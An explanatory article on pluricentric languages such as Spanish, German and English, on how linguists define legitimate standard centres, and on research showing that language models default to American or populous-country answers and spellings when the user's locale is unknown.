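# How an AI assistant should choose defaults when several standards are equally legitimate and the user's community is unknown

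## What is a pluricentric language, and why does it bear on an assistant's defaults?

The correct answer to *¿Cuál es el número de emergencia?* ("What is the emergency number?") depends on the country. In Spain it is 112 (administracion.gob.es), and in Mexico it is 911 (Centro Nacional de Información, 2024, *Estadística nacional de llamadas de emergencia al número único 9-1-1*). Both numbers have the same international standing. *Número de emergencia común para África* (2024), published by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, restates the agency's recommendation that a country planning to introduce an emergency number may use either one.

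An AI assistant often receives such a question with no country attached. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models on 44 such questions in 12 languages, with nothing in the wording to show where the user was. In one example, a model that was asked the emergency question in Spanish replied "911", which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain.

The assistant also has to choose the wording of its reply. The word for a mobile phone is *móvil* in Spain and *celular* in Mexico, and advice to a group of people uses *vosotros* in most of Spain and *ustedes* in Mexico. The level of formality can vary too. A leaflet from the Comunidad de Madrid (2025) uses the familiar *cuelga* ("hang up"), while Poder Judicial CDMX's *Emergencias 911*, a Mexico City leaflet, uses the formal *no cuelgue* ("don't hang up"). Two leaflets are little evidence of a national difference,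 and both forms are standard in both countries, but anyone writing the sentence has to choose one. A model that answers at any length has therefore chosen its wording as well as a phone number, even if nobody planned the choice.

### Languages with several centres

A pluricentric language, such as Spanish, has several codified standard varieties, each authoritative in its own country or community. A centre is a country, institution or community whose standard is authoritative for its members. To codify a standard is to record it in works that people accept as authoritative, which for a language are dictionaries, grammars and spelling rules. Other fields also have centres and codified standards. For example, a parliament codifies its tax rules in statutes, and a national medical body codifies its advice in guidelines.

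Pluricentric languages usually come about through politics. Muhr (2025), in *Introduction*, describes languages that have an official function in more than one political entity and develop different norms in each over time. English began to do this after American independence. It has no language academy, so dictionary editors do most of the codifying, from Noah Webster's first American dictionary in 1806 to Australia's Macquarie Dictionary in 1981. Austria has had a national dictionary of Austrian German since 1951, and an Austrian newspaper prints *Jänner* for January where a German one prints *Januar*. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *P3B3*, give some of the differences between the European and Brazilian standards of Portuguese: a bus is an *autocarro* in Lisbon and an *ônibus* in São Paulo, the usual word for "you" differs (*tu* or *você*), and pronouns are placed differently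 around the verb. Standard Mandarin Chinese is called Putonghua in mainland China, Guoyu in Taiwan and Huayu in Singapore. Its vocabulary differs somewhat between them, and Taiwan writes it in traditional characters while the other two use simplified ones. Japanese, by contrast, is monocentric, meaning that it has a single standard.

These standards are distinct from dialects. *Jänner*, for example, is standard in Austria, and schools and ministries in Vienna use it. Austria also has dialects, which relate to Austrian Standard German roughly as Germany's dialects relate to its own standard.

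How much it takes to count as pluricentric is less settled than the short definition suggests. *What is a pluricentric language?*, a page on the website of an international working group on the subject, has a list of six criteria:

- use in at least two nations that act as centres
- official status there, or a strong awareness among speakers that makes up for its absence
- enough linguistic distance between the varieties
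- speakers' acceptance that the language is pluricentric
- relevance to their identity
- codification in books of reference

A language needs to meet only one of the six criteria to qualify as pluricentric, and most meet only some. Codification was added to the list late, because a variety without reference books has trouble gaining recognition.

Reference books alone are not enough, though. *The history of the theory of pluricentricity*, the chapter that follows Muhr's introduction, recounts that Spanish American countries published dictionaries of their national vocabulary from the 1860s onwards, most of which listed the local words as "barbarisms" to avoid. This attitude ended only in 2010, when the Spanish-language academies jointly published a dictionary of American usage. An entry can therefore record a usage while denying it any authority, which is why the definition of codification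 requires acceptance as well as a record.

### Where the concept came from

Most accounts begin with the American linguist William Stewart, who in 1962 and 1968 distinguished monocentric standardisation, with one set of universally accepted norms, from polycentric standardisation, with several sets side by side. Stewart also called standardisation endonormative when a country models its standard on its own usage, and exonormative when it takes the model from abroad. The nineteenth-century Spanish American dictionaries were exonormative.

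The idea is older than Stewart's terms. *The history of the theory of pluricentricity* traces it to two linguists. Heinz Kloss, a German, published a book on the Germanic languages in 1952 that distinguished those confined to one country from those that several countries share, like English and German. Elise Riesel, an Austrian-born linguist in the Soviet Union, wrote in 1953 about the "national varieties" of German. Kloss adopted Stewart's terminology in the 1970s and described the varieties of a pluricentric language as having equal rights, each valid in its own state.

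*Pluricentric languages* (Clyne 1991, though linguists usually date it to 1992) gave the subject its present form. The collection covers languages from English, Spanish and German to Tamil, Armenian and Malay. Michael Clyne's definition, still the most often quoted, is that a pluricentric language has several interacting centres, each of which provides a national variety with at least some codified norms of its own. Clyne also observed that the centres almost never have equal status in practice, even if they are equal in principle.

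According to the *Introduction* to a 2021 issue of the journal *Sociolinguistica*, Stewart's polycentricity covered different standards of one language, whether within one nation or across several, while later writers mostly kept the term for standards that belong to different states. Stewart also named religious identity as one reason a language might acquire more than one standard. The older, wider sense is more useful for the questions people bring to an assistant, because the authority that applies to a user may be a province, a profession or a religious community.

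### Form, conventions and content

A default is what a model does when neither the user nor the deployer (the business or developer that builds the model into a product) has specified a centre. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, uses the word for behaviours that users or developers can override. Those defaults are written down, but a model's habit of writing *celular* is also a default, even if no one at the company ever discussed it.

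A default can settle a reply's form (its spelling and word choice), its conventions (such as date formats and units), and its content (whose law, guideline or telephone number it gives).

| | Spanish: Spain / Mexico | English: UK / US |
|---|---|---|
| Form | *móvil* / *celular* | *colour*, *flat* / *color*, *apartment* |
| Conventions | 1,5 / 1.5 | 3/4 means 3 April / March 4 |
| Content | emergency number 112 / 911 | personal tax year ends 5 April / December 31 |

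Software engineers have long grouped much of the first two rows into what they call a locale, a combination of language and region. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2026), a technical standard for exchanging such data, defines a locale as an identifier for a set of preferences that large groups of people tend to share. The tag "en-US" stands for American English, and "es-419" for Latin American Spanish. The data behind a tag traditionally cover dates, times, numbers, currencies, units and the sorting order of lists, but not tax law. Researchers who study language models use the word more broadly. In their usage, a locale such as Portuguese in Portugal fixes spelling, units, formats and often facts. This broader usage suits an assistant better.

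The number of centres depends on the row of the table. *It's the same but not the same* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) divides Spanish into seven varieties by grammar and vocabulary, with Mexico and Central America together in one. Mor-Lan and colleagues, whose questions concern facts, needed separate answers for 20 Spanish-speaking locales. A Salvadoran might read a reply in Mexican Spanish with little difficulty and still get the wrong country's tax deadline from it. Similarly, the tag "es-419", for Latin American Spanish, helps somewhat in choosing words but doesn't determine which tax deadline applies, because Latin America has no common tax authority.

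The rows can also point to different centres for the same person. A Mexican student in Madrid may well prefer *celular* but needs 112 as the emergency number. Natural wording depends on where people grew up and went to school, whereas the right emergency number depends on where they are, and the right tax rule on where they are resident, which may be a third place. Mor-Lan and colleagues make a related distinction between fluency, the ability to write good text in a language, and localisation, the grounding of that text in the circumstances of its speakers. They point out that French is an official language of 29 countries. The ability to write good French therefore gives a model very little basis for choosing which country's law to cite.

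Ordinary software can avoid much of this problem. The Unicode Consortium recommends that programs store data in a language-neutral form and format it for the user at the end, so a calendar can store one date and show it as 3/4 or 4/3 depending on the reader. A language model normally has no such final step. It settles the spelling, the date format and the fact as it writes the sentence, and if nothing has specified a centre by then, the model uses its default.

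### How a model comes to have a default

Much of a model's default comes from its training text, which mixes documents from many countries, usually without labels showing where each came from. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) give the example of asking a model "When does the school year start?" It will answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, India and Japan. They suspect that the model has memorised the other dates too but has never learned which country each belongs to.

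To test this, they trained small models from scratch on English-language news, some with a header on each article giving its web address, country and continent, and some without. They then asked each of 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country each time so that the correct answer changed. At three billion parameters, the models' preferences shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs with the headers in training and 21.4% without. This small but real gain suggests that missing labels are part of the explanation, though the models were small and failed on most pairs either way.

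The mixture is also uneven. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched training data for 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and found the American forms more common in all six collections of raw text they examined. Post-training, which teaches a model that has already learned from raw text to follow instructions and prefer some replies over others, does not correct this imbalance. In the 21 public post-training datasets they checked, 76% of the matched forms were American. Post-training can change the content of replies as well as their spelling. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that post-trained models tended to list more countries' answers to a single question.

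The product built around a model can then override the defaults the model learned in training. Its developer may write a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, which can name a centre ("answer for users in Portugal"). The product may also give the model location data. DuckDuckGo gives the models behind its chat service, Duck.ai, the date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units, which it guesses from the internet address of the user's device. City-level location is optional and off by default. These settings cover some conventions but leave the choice of words and laws mostly to the model. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from the internet address to give local results, and a VPN, which routes traffic through another place, can make the estimate wrong. For the Mexican student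 in Madrid, even a correct estimate would give the right number but quite possibly the wrong word for the phone, because it shows only where the device is.

A developer who wants to choose a default rather than inherit one has three broad strategies. The first is to serve the dominant centre, the standard with the most speakers, power or prestige. If the measure is number of speakers, the assistant answers the Spanish question with Mexico's number in Mexican wording. The second is explicit variety selection, in which the user or the deployer specifies the centre through a setting, a language tag or an instruction. The third is a neutral default, a reply meant to favour no centre. It avoids regionally marked words, stays general or lists several centres' answers together, as the Mexico City leaflet does when it prints 911 for several countries in the Americas and 112 for Europe.

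## What makes a centre legitimate, and why are equal centres treated unequally?

All three strategies require someone to decide which centres to recognise. The obvious choice is one per country, which works well for emergency numbers. It needs more justification for language, because a word is not correct merely because speakers in a particular country use it.

Ammon (2015), in *On the social forces that determine what is standard in a language*, recounts the case of a Swiss boy who failed the entrance test for a selective school over one sentence, about a rooster sitting on the roof of a shed. The examiners rejected three expressions in it: *Güggel* for the rooster, *hockt* for "sits" and *vom Schopf* for "of the shed". The boy's father showed the court the Duden spelling dictionary, which labelled all three as Swiss but not as non-standard. The court ruled that the school had to accept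 them, and the boy passed. Ammon adds that nobody could have defended the same words as standard in Germany.

### The tests for a centre

The dictionary settled the case because Swiss authorities recognised it. Ulrich Ammon, a German sociolinguist, made this kind of recognition part of a model in which four groups decide what is standard. Model speakers and writers, today mostly journalists and newsreaders, supply the usage that others copy. Codifiers record it in a codex, Ammon's word for the dictionaries, grammars and style guides used to correct language. Experts, mostly academic linguists, review the codex and sometimes get it changed. Norm authorities, such as teachers and copy editors, correct other people's language as part of their job. A form is indisputably standard only if all four groups treat it as standard.

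Everyone else has at most an indirect influence. German speakers have said *dem Vater sein Hut* ("the father his hat") for centuries, and it is still non-standard. Codifiers can consult the public, but nothing obliges them to. When compiling a 2009 pronunciation dictionary for reunified Germany, they played recordings of television newsreaders to representative samples of the population and followed the listeners' preferences.

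Ammon also separates two ideas that people tend to confuse when they call a norm "legitimate". A norm is valid if the person enforcing it has the backing of a higher authority, as a teacher has from a school board, and legitimate if most of the community accepts it. Ammon remembers a teacher, poorly trained in wartime, who taught a class to spell the conjunction *dass* ("that") with a single s. The norm existed for the pupils because they had to obey it, but it was never valid, as became clear when their parents complained.

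The four groups can also disagree, and in Austria even the official dictionary did not settle the standard alone. The 1979 edition of that dictionary, the *Österreichisches Wörterbuch*, added many words and left a good number of them unmarked, which classed them as standard. Peter Wiesinger, a linguist at the University of Vienna, published a long list of entries to delete or mark as non-standard, and teachers' unions rejected the edition as a guide for correcting schoolwork. A revised edition followed only six years later. Its editors dropped the regional word *Goaß* (goat) and marked *gatschig* (mushy) as dialect, but left *brocken* (to pick) unmarked against Wiesinger's advice.

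Ammon ranked whole centres by whether the language has official status in a place and whether the place has its own codex. These tests give ten centres for German, which Darquennes (2021) sets out in *On the elasticity of centres and the possibility of multiple roofs*.

| Type of centre | Official status | Own codex | Centres of German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | yes | Germany, Austria, German-speaking Switzerland |
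| Half | yes | no | Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, South Tyrol, East Belgium |
| Quarter | no | no | Romania, Namibia, Mennonite settlements in the Americas |

A centre needs few words of its own, because a distinctive combination of shared words is enough. Austria has some words that are standard nowhere else, such as *Marille* for apricot. But *Matura*, the school-leaving examination, is standard in Austria and Switzerland, and *Januar* is standard in Switzerland and Germany, so the two together point to Switzerland. Darquennes finds the scheme uneven because half and quarter centres qualify on vocabulary alone, while full centres must also differ in areas such as grammar and pronunciation. Regions that straddle a border hardly appear in the scheme.

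The codex test is hardest to apply to English. The linguist Martin Durrell has argued that Britain, at least, has no dictionary or grammar that could validly be used to correct people. Ammon thinks this standard is too strict, because a codex needs neither state backing nor clear boundaries. A private dictionary such as Merriam-Webster's counts if a teacher can cite it to defend a correction. The Goethe-Institut's *Which German?* points out that German has no single legitimised body either. Education ministers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland have some authority, but the public row over the 1996 spelling reform showed how little they could enforce. A test that required a language academy would leave both languages without a legitimate centre.

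### Whose norms a centre follows

A centre may also take its codex from another centre. Stewart's terms endonormative and exonormative name the two ends of a scale, and most centres fall between them. In Ammon's view, a centre has limited autonomy if parts of its codex come from another centre, or if its codifiers and teachers take their model texts from abroad. By that measure, the Swiss boy's victory was a mixed one for Switzerland, because the dictionary that protected the Swiss words came from Germany. In 1989 Ammon ranked centres mainly on this scale, from full centres, whose norms are all their own, to rudimentary ones, which import most of theirs.

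Rudolf Muhr's *What is a non-dominant variety?* lists the features of a language's weaker centres. A non-dominant variety typically has few speakers and little political or economic power, and is spoken outside the language's historical heartland. Its codification is limited or follows foreign rules, and its own dictionaries label native words "colloquial" or "dialectal". Its speakers use the national norm every day, though officials disparage it, and admire an official norm that they seldom use.

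Muhr requires only one or several of these features, which makes the list a poor test of non-dominance. American English has two of them, because it arose through colonial expansion and outside the heartland of English, yet hardly anyone would call it non-dominant. The list is more useful as a description of what usually happens to a standard with little power behind it.

### How equal centres become unequal

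Linguists use the term asymmetric pluricentricity for centres that are equal in principle but treated unequally in practice. *The history of the theory of pluricentricity* quotes Michael Clyne's remarks on this asymmetry one by one, and together they describe a chain of causes.

Unequal treatment begins with resources. Population, wealth, political power and a claim to be the language's original home all raise a country in what Clyne called the "pecking order". Publishers of grammars and dictionaries usually have their offices in the dominant countries, as Muhr (2012) notes in *Linguistic Features/Beliefs of dominant nations*, and those countries can afford to spread their variety through language courses abroad. Foreign learners can then easily mistake that variety for German or French as a whole.

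People who grow up in the dominant country come to a similar view, because they seldom need to know another standard. In interviews that Clyne, Norrby and Warren published in 2009, 40% of the participants from Sweden said they knew nothing about Finland Swedish, the standard of Finland's Swedish-speaking minority, which is about 5% of the population. Only 3% of the Finland-Swedish participants knew nothing about Sweden's variety. When people from a dominant country do meet another standard, they tend to take it for a regional dialect, because some of its forms also occur in dialects at home. Clyne wrote that they see such varieties as "deviant, non-standard and exotic, cute, charming, and somewhat archaic". Many also believe the differences exist only in speech.

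Members of the smaller centres often also regard the dominant variety as the standard. Their cultural elites defer to the larger country's norms, partly because the most distinctive local forms are associated with dialect and low social class. When speakers of two national varieties talk to each other, the one from the smaller centre usually adapts. Muhr (2012), in *Beliefs and attitudes of dominant varieties and monocentrism*, adds that these elites hesitate to codify local norms for fear of cutting the link with the dominant variety and lowering the market value of their own. Teachers then have fewer local reference books to consult when a pupil writes a local word, and the dominant standard seems even more like the language itself. As a result, people perceive the dominant norm as what Muhr calls "the default norm", a description that fits an AI assistant rather well.

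Most of this account is expert judgement. Clyne drew it from a collection of studies of 17 languages, and Muhr extended it as an advocate of the smaller varieties. The Swedish interviews measure only one step in it. Dominance is also relative. The handbook chapter *Pluricentric languages* (Norrby, Lindström and colleagues, 2020) describes Britain and the United States as fairly evenly matched, and Australian English as dominant in the Pacific but non-dominant beside American English. The sources of rank can also conflict. Portugal is the historical home of Portuguese, but Brazil has far more speakers, and Clyne observed that Brazilians are generally unfamiliar with the European standard. A developer who wants to serve the dominant centre therefore has to specify in what respect it is dominant.

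French is an extreme case of unequal treatment. The first French dictionary from outside France, a glossary of Canadian French, appeared in 1880, almost two centuries after the French Academy's first dictionary. According to *The history of the theory of pluricentricity*, no other variety outside France had a dictionary before the early 1980s, although twelve French colonies in Africa had become independent in 1960 alone. Muhr's *Stages of pluricentricity* (2016) lists French among the languages whose pluricentric status is denied by speakers of the dominant variety or by the whole language community.

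Quebec has gone furthest in contesting this. Oakes (2019), in *Pluricentric linguistic justice in Quebec*, describes a long debate over whether Quebecers should follow a standard set in France or a local one that reflects socially acceptable usage in Quebec. A 2021 article with the same main title calls the evidence on what ordinary Quebecers prefer largely ambiguous. This makes the local standard's legitimacy hard to judge, since acceptance is one of the tests for a centre. French speakers elsewhere in Canada seem even less secure about their French. Wernicke, in *Orientations to French Language Varieties*, links their doubts to a lasting orientation towards the Parisian norm. Textbooks in North America reinforce this orientation by implying that everyone in metropolitan France speaks the same variety.

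Austria's standard has not been readily recognised either, despite its national dictionary. Ammon recalled that in the 1970s even linguists generally regarded Germany's standard as the only correct German. Schools in pluricentric countries mostly ignore the differences between national standards, according to *Stages of pluricentricity*. Muhr names one exception, an Austrian education ministry brochure on Austrian German, but criticises it as submissive towards Germany.

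Attitudes in Austrian schools now look more confident. Ransmayr's *Conceptualization of German from an Austrian perspective* reports a nationwide survey in which most teachers and students thought of German as a language with several standards. Belief in a distinct Austrian standard was especially common among norm authorities. This is good evidence that the community accepts the Austrian standard, but weaker evidence about behaviour, because people can believe in their own standard and still switch to *Januar* when they write to someone in Hamburg.

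### Countries or regions?

Some linguists doubt that countries are the right units. In 1994 Norbert Richard Wolf argued that German is "pluriareal", meaning that its standard varies by region and that nations cannot be linguistic centres, because usage overlaps across borders and differs within them. Hermann Scheuringer made a similar argument, and from the mid-2000s Stephan Elspaß and others developed the idea into a research programme.

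Elspaß and Konstantin Niehaus's best evidence is that usage in the German-speaking area divides along north-south and east-west lines that cut across Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so people on two sides of a border may share a word that many of their compatriots don't use. Ransmayr (2023), who works with the pluricentric model, accepts in *Austrian German* that even the standard language varies by region as well as by state. Elspaß and Niehaus also argue that if states create varieties, German lost a national variety when East Germany ceased to exist on 3 October 1990. Yet people in Leipzig presumably went on writing much as before.

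Defenders of pluricentricity reply that a standard depends on what people in authority accept, and that authority does stop at the border. A teacher in Salzburg and another a few kilometres away in Bavaria may hear the same words in the street, but they answer to different ministries and can appeal to different dictionaries. People also value national forms as signs of their identity, which a map of word frequencies does not show.

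Stefan Dollinger, an Austrian-Canadian linguist, takes the argument further in *The Pluricentricity Debate* (2019). He argues that "pluriareal" is just another word for geographical variation, which every language has, and so explains nothing about standards. He attributes the resistance to pluricentricity to a "One Standard German Axiom", an inherited assumption that German has a single standard, which would make anything different in Austria merely regional. He traces this assumption to a history of German published in 1781. Several prominent scholars of German call the axiom Dollinger's own construct, and it is difficult to test because people rarely write down what they take for granted.

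National loyalties play some part in the dispute. Norrby and colleagues observe that researchers who represent dominant varieties tend to play down national differences, while those committed to non-dominant ones emphasise them. Wolf and Scheuringer are exceptions, since both are of Austrian origin yet began the pluriareal critique.

The linguist Peter Auer argues that neither model can replace the other, because the pluriareal model describes usage and the pluricentric model describes norms. A map of where people write *Marille* therefore doesn't conflict with a rule about which words a Viennese teacher must accept. This seems right and settles much of the dispute, but not all of it, because in Ammon's model the regular usage of newspapers and broadcasters is itself a source of norms. If newspapers in Munich and Salzburg routinely print the same word, there is a case for treating it as standard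 in both cities, whatever the dictionaries contain.

Evidence about usage therefore still matters, but the two camps disagree about that evidence too. In 2010 the pluriareal group began a large study of regional variation in German grammar. Muhr, an opponent of the group, concluded from a corpus of 19 billion words that the pluriareal model does not hold. Ransmayr proposes combining the two models.

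### Drawing up a list

For a developer who has to list centres, state borders have obvious attractions. The list is short and public, and nearly every entry comes with a ministry, a school system and a standard code that software already uses. Borders also suit much of the content of replies, because tax rules follow jurisdictions. (Whether a state may speak for every community inside it is a separate matter.)

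For wording, a list of states misses some centres. Yiddish and Western Armenian have no state of their own, but *Stages of pluricentricity* counts them as pluricentric because their speakers' strong awareness of a common language takes the place of a state. Ammon recognised Bavaria as a centre within Germany, and an area covering France and French-speaking Switzerland as a centre that crosses a border. Darquennes would let a centre be a state, part of one or a transborder area, depending on the purpose. This definition fits the facts better, but it gives up the main advantage of state borders, which is that most people already agree where they are.

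A developer can use different lists for different purposes. Like the Mexican student in Madrid, a German speaker in South Tyrol, northern Italy, may need one centre for wording and another for law. A list that stores wording and law separately can represent this person, whereas an assistant using a list of countries will offer either German with the wrong law or the right law in Italian. It would also help to record whether each entry is there because of its official status, its codex, its writers' usage or its community's acceptance, since these tests often give different results.

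*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a translation project at Meta, took a simpler approach. It labelled each of the roughly 200 languages its model covered with one code for the language and one for the script. Rival standards got separate entries if they differed in either code. Chinese appeared in both simplified and traditional characters, and Kashmiri in both Arabic and Devanagari script. Norway's two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, had an entry each, as did Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, but Montenegrin had none. Such labels also work for languages that have no academy or official dictionary.

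However, they do not distinguish standards that share a language code and a script. German, French, Spanish, Portuguese and English each had a single entry. The three full centres of German became one target language, so a user in Vienna could not ask for *Jänner*, the Austrian word for January.

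## Which centre do models serve when the user names none?

If neither the user nor the deployer picks a centre, the choice depends on habits the model acquired in training. Researchers have measured these habits by asking models for facts and by examining their spelling and wording. When asked a factual question in a language other than English, models give the American answer about twice as often as coincidence would explain. Among countries that share a language, they favour populous and Western ones. When they write in English, they mostly use American spelling and wording.

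### Questions with the country left out

The evidence on facts comes mainly from LocQA, the set of 44 questions that Mor-Lan and colleagues put to 32 models. The questions have definite answers that differ between countries and rarely change. Besides the emergency number, they cover topics such as the drinking age, the shape of a stop sign, the first workday of the week and the most common phone greeting. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and, for each language, looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers. A second annotator checked every translation and answer.

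This produced 49 locales with 44 answers each, for a total of 2,156. Spanish has 20 locales, including the United States. English and French have seven each, German has three, and Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Portuguese have two each. Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The Chinese locales are China and Singapore, so the test can't show how models treat Taiwan.

The annotators had to keep the questions ambiguous. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament, because *Knesset* would have identified the country. If countries used different words for something and none was more official, the annotators chose the word from the most populous country, so some questions may have contained a faint hint of that country. The team tried to avoid topics whose vocabulary varies.

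Each model received only the question, without instructions or location data, so the results describe the models themselves, not the products companies build around them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each reply with the answer key and listed the answers the reply offered as correct, leaving out any mentioned only as a contrast ("unlike in the US...").

### How the scoring works

Mor-Lan and colleagues use two measures. Global bias is the pull towards the United States:

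> global bias = (share of questions whose reply includes the US answer) − (share of local answers that equal the US answer)

The subtraction allows for answers that match America's by coincidence. Indonesia's drinking age is 21, like America's, so a reply of "21" to a question in Indonesian may be correct. The team calculated the figure for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged them.

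Regional bias concerns countries that share a language. Each country gets a score:

> regional score = (the country's share of all matches in the replies) ÷ (its expected share of matches)

A reply matches every country whose answer it includes. Each country's expected share comes from the answer key. For each question, a country gets one point for every country with the same answer, including itself, because a reply meant for any of them would match it too. Its expected share is its total points divided by the total for all countries. The model over-represents a country that scores above 1 and under-represents one that scores below 1.

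Suppose that two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, share a language, and that a model answers four questions in it.

| Question | US answer | Norland | Sudland | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | 112 | 911 | 911 |
| Drinking age | 21 | 18 | 18 | 18 or 21 |
| First workday | Monday | Monday | Sunday | Monday |
| Currency | dollar | crown | peso | crown |

Three of the four replies (75%) give the US answer. Two of the eight local answers (25%), Sudland's 911 and Norland's Monday, are the same as the US answer, so global bias is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The replies match Norland three times and Sudland twice, or 60% and 40% of the matches. Each country has five points in the answer key, so each should have 50% of the matches. Norland's regional score is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and Sudland's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

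### How often the American answer appears

On average, the models included the US answer in 50% of replies to non-English questions, against an expected 26%, which gives a global bias of 0.24. Falcon 3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, scored close to zero, and Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42.

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the replies by how the American material got in.

| Type | Share of replies | Example |
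|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the reply gives a correct local answer and adds the US one | 17.5% | A Korean question about "my" international phone code brings +82 for Korea, but also +1 for the US and Canada and +81 for Japan |
| Selection: the reply prefers an answer that fits the US and only some of the language's countries | 8.7% | A Spanish question about the emergency number brings only 911 |
| Erasure: the US answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | A French question about when "the constitution" was signed brings 17 September 1787 |
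| Framing: the reply explains the local answer by comparison with the US | 1.4% | A Spanish question about verb forms brings a comparison with English |

The remaining cases were coincidences like the Indonesian drinking age.

Some of these types matter much more than others. A Korean reader who sees +82 beside +1 has the right code and an extra line they don't need. A French reader who gets the date of the American constitution has nothing useful, and a Spaniard who gets only 911 has the wrong number. Selection and erasure together make up about 15% of replies, which is a better estimate of how often the American default could mislead someone than the headline 50%. The study had no users, so it couldn't measure whether people noticed such answers or acted on them.

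The judge seems fairly reliable. Humans agreed with 92% of a sample of 80 decisions, but the sample included fewer than seven per language. When the team repeated the scoring with GPT-5-mini as judge, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.99 for the global scores and 0.95 for the regional ones, though both models could make the same mistakes.

The scores of individual models are less reliable than the average. The judge found no answer from the key in 18.2% of replies, with rates for individual models ranging from 5% to 51%. Such replies automatically lower global bias, so a model can score well by being vague. Models that gave concrete answers more often tended to have higher global bias (a correlation of 0.80). Excluding replies with no answer from the key left the models in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81).

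Global bias also varied by topic. It was strongest for questions about the state and public life (0.30) and weak for law (0.05) and for leisure and culture (0.07). The last two categories have only about three questions each, so their low figures may not hold for other questions on those topics.

Results on values are more mixed. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked nine models, in four languages, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. A model's score for each topic was the share of imaginary people in favour, leaving out those who were neutral. They checked whether the pattern of scores was closer to real survey data from the United States or from the countries where people speak the language. All nine models were closer to the United States in English and in Portuguese, but only one was in Danish, and none in Dutch.

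Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a language whose speakers live mostly in one country gives a model a more uniform picture of local values. This fits their four languages, though Dutch is an awkward example because it has a second centre in Belgium. Their models were also older and gave rather inconsistent answers to repeated questions. The result doesn't really contradict LocQA, because the two tests measure different things. For example, a reply in Danish can closely follow Danish opinion and still include an American phone number.

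### Which countries win within a language

Among Spanish-speaking locales, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

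Mor-Lan and colleagues compared each country's average score with the number of people there who speak the language. The score rises by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers. Mexico has roughly 20 times as many people as El Salvador, so the fitted curve predicts a gap of only about 0.25 between their scores. Models favour big countries, but by much less than they would if each country were weighted by its number of speakers.

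The logarithm of population explains 41% of the variation between countries, compared with 14% for population itself. Population does not explain why Spain is among the winners, since Mexico has more than twice as many people. Clyne's account of how centres gain rank would predict this, because population is only one of its factors. A likely reason is that richer countries put more text online per person. LocQA does not test this, but the number of web pages from each country might well fit the scores better than the number of speakers.

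### Why assistants list several countries

Most people use models that have gone through post-training. To see what this stage changes, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open models with their base versions, which had learned only from raw text. A base model tends to continue a text instead of answering a question, so the team first showed both versions three worked examples that were neutral between countries, such as "What is 2+2?"

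The base versions usually gave one country's answer, while the post-trained versions gave more answers per question. Regional bias mostly fell, because a reply that lists Spain, Mexico and Argentina favours each of them less than a reply that gives only that country. Global bias rose in every model family, because the lists often included the United States.

The likely reason is that post-training rewards replies that people find helpful, and a list is a safe way to help a reader whose country is unknown. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is uneven. The increase in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the rise in global bias, but at only 0.47 with the fall in regional bias. With so few models, the weaker correlation could be chance.

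Part of the rise in global bias also comes from how it is measured. The expected share of US answers assumes one answer per reply, so any model that gives more will exceed it. Suppose the model in the invented example had listed both countries' answers every time and had no tendency to favour American ones: "112 or 911", "18", "Monday or Sunday", "crown or peso". Norland and Sudland would each score 1.0, which is perfect regional balance. But the US answer would still appear in two of the four replies, against an expected 25%, giving a global bias of 0.25.

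This cannot be the whole explanation. Korean has only two locales in LocQA, North and South Korea, and neither would lead a model to mention +1. Models apparently default to the United States when they give an example from another country. Still, Mor-Lan and colleagues' term for the rise, "Cultural Alignment Tax", seems too harsh for a change that also leads models to include Bolivia.

### American English from the data to the reply

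LocQA shows what models do by default but gives little evidence of where those defaults come from. Nayeem and Rafiei traced one default, the use of American rather than British English, through the stages of building a model.

**Training data.** Their counts of 1,538 spelling pairs, such as *color* and *colour*, and 275 vocabulary pairs, such as *elevator* and *lift*, showed an American majority throughout the training data. In the six collections of raw text, the average American share for spelling ranged from 73% on Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of unpublished novels. For vocabulary it was lower, from 61% to 75%. The 21 post-training datasets were 76% American overall, with a range of 65% to 90%. Those that teach a model which replies to prefer or which are safe were 81% American.

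These counts are rough because they ignore what a word means in its sentence. British writers also use *program* for software, and some British publishers prefer *-ize* to *-ise*, so some forms counted as American are also correct British English. Similarly, *flat* counts as British even when it describes a surface. Nayeem and Rafiei removed the pair *mail* and *post* from one dataset because *post* there usually meant a message on a website. An equal split between American and British forms is also not an obvious target, because the United States has about five times Britain's population, but many other countries, including India, largely follow British conventions.

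A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads and writes. Common words tend to stay whole, while rarer ones break into several tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses an average of 2.65 tokens for the American spellings and 2.77 for the British ones, a gap of about 5%. For vocabulary pairs the gap is 16%. Eight of the nine tokenizers in the study used fewer tokens for American spellings, and all nine used fewer for American vocabulary. Some of the spelling gap may arise because British forms like *colour* and *travelled* are longer.

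Developers also reuse one another's tokenizers. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits every word on both lists exactly as GPT-4's does. A developer's country is therefore a poor guide to which variety of English its model handles most easily.

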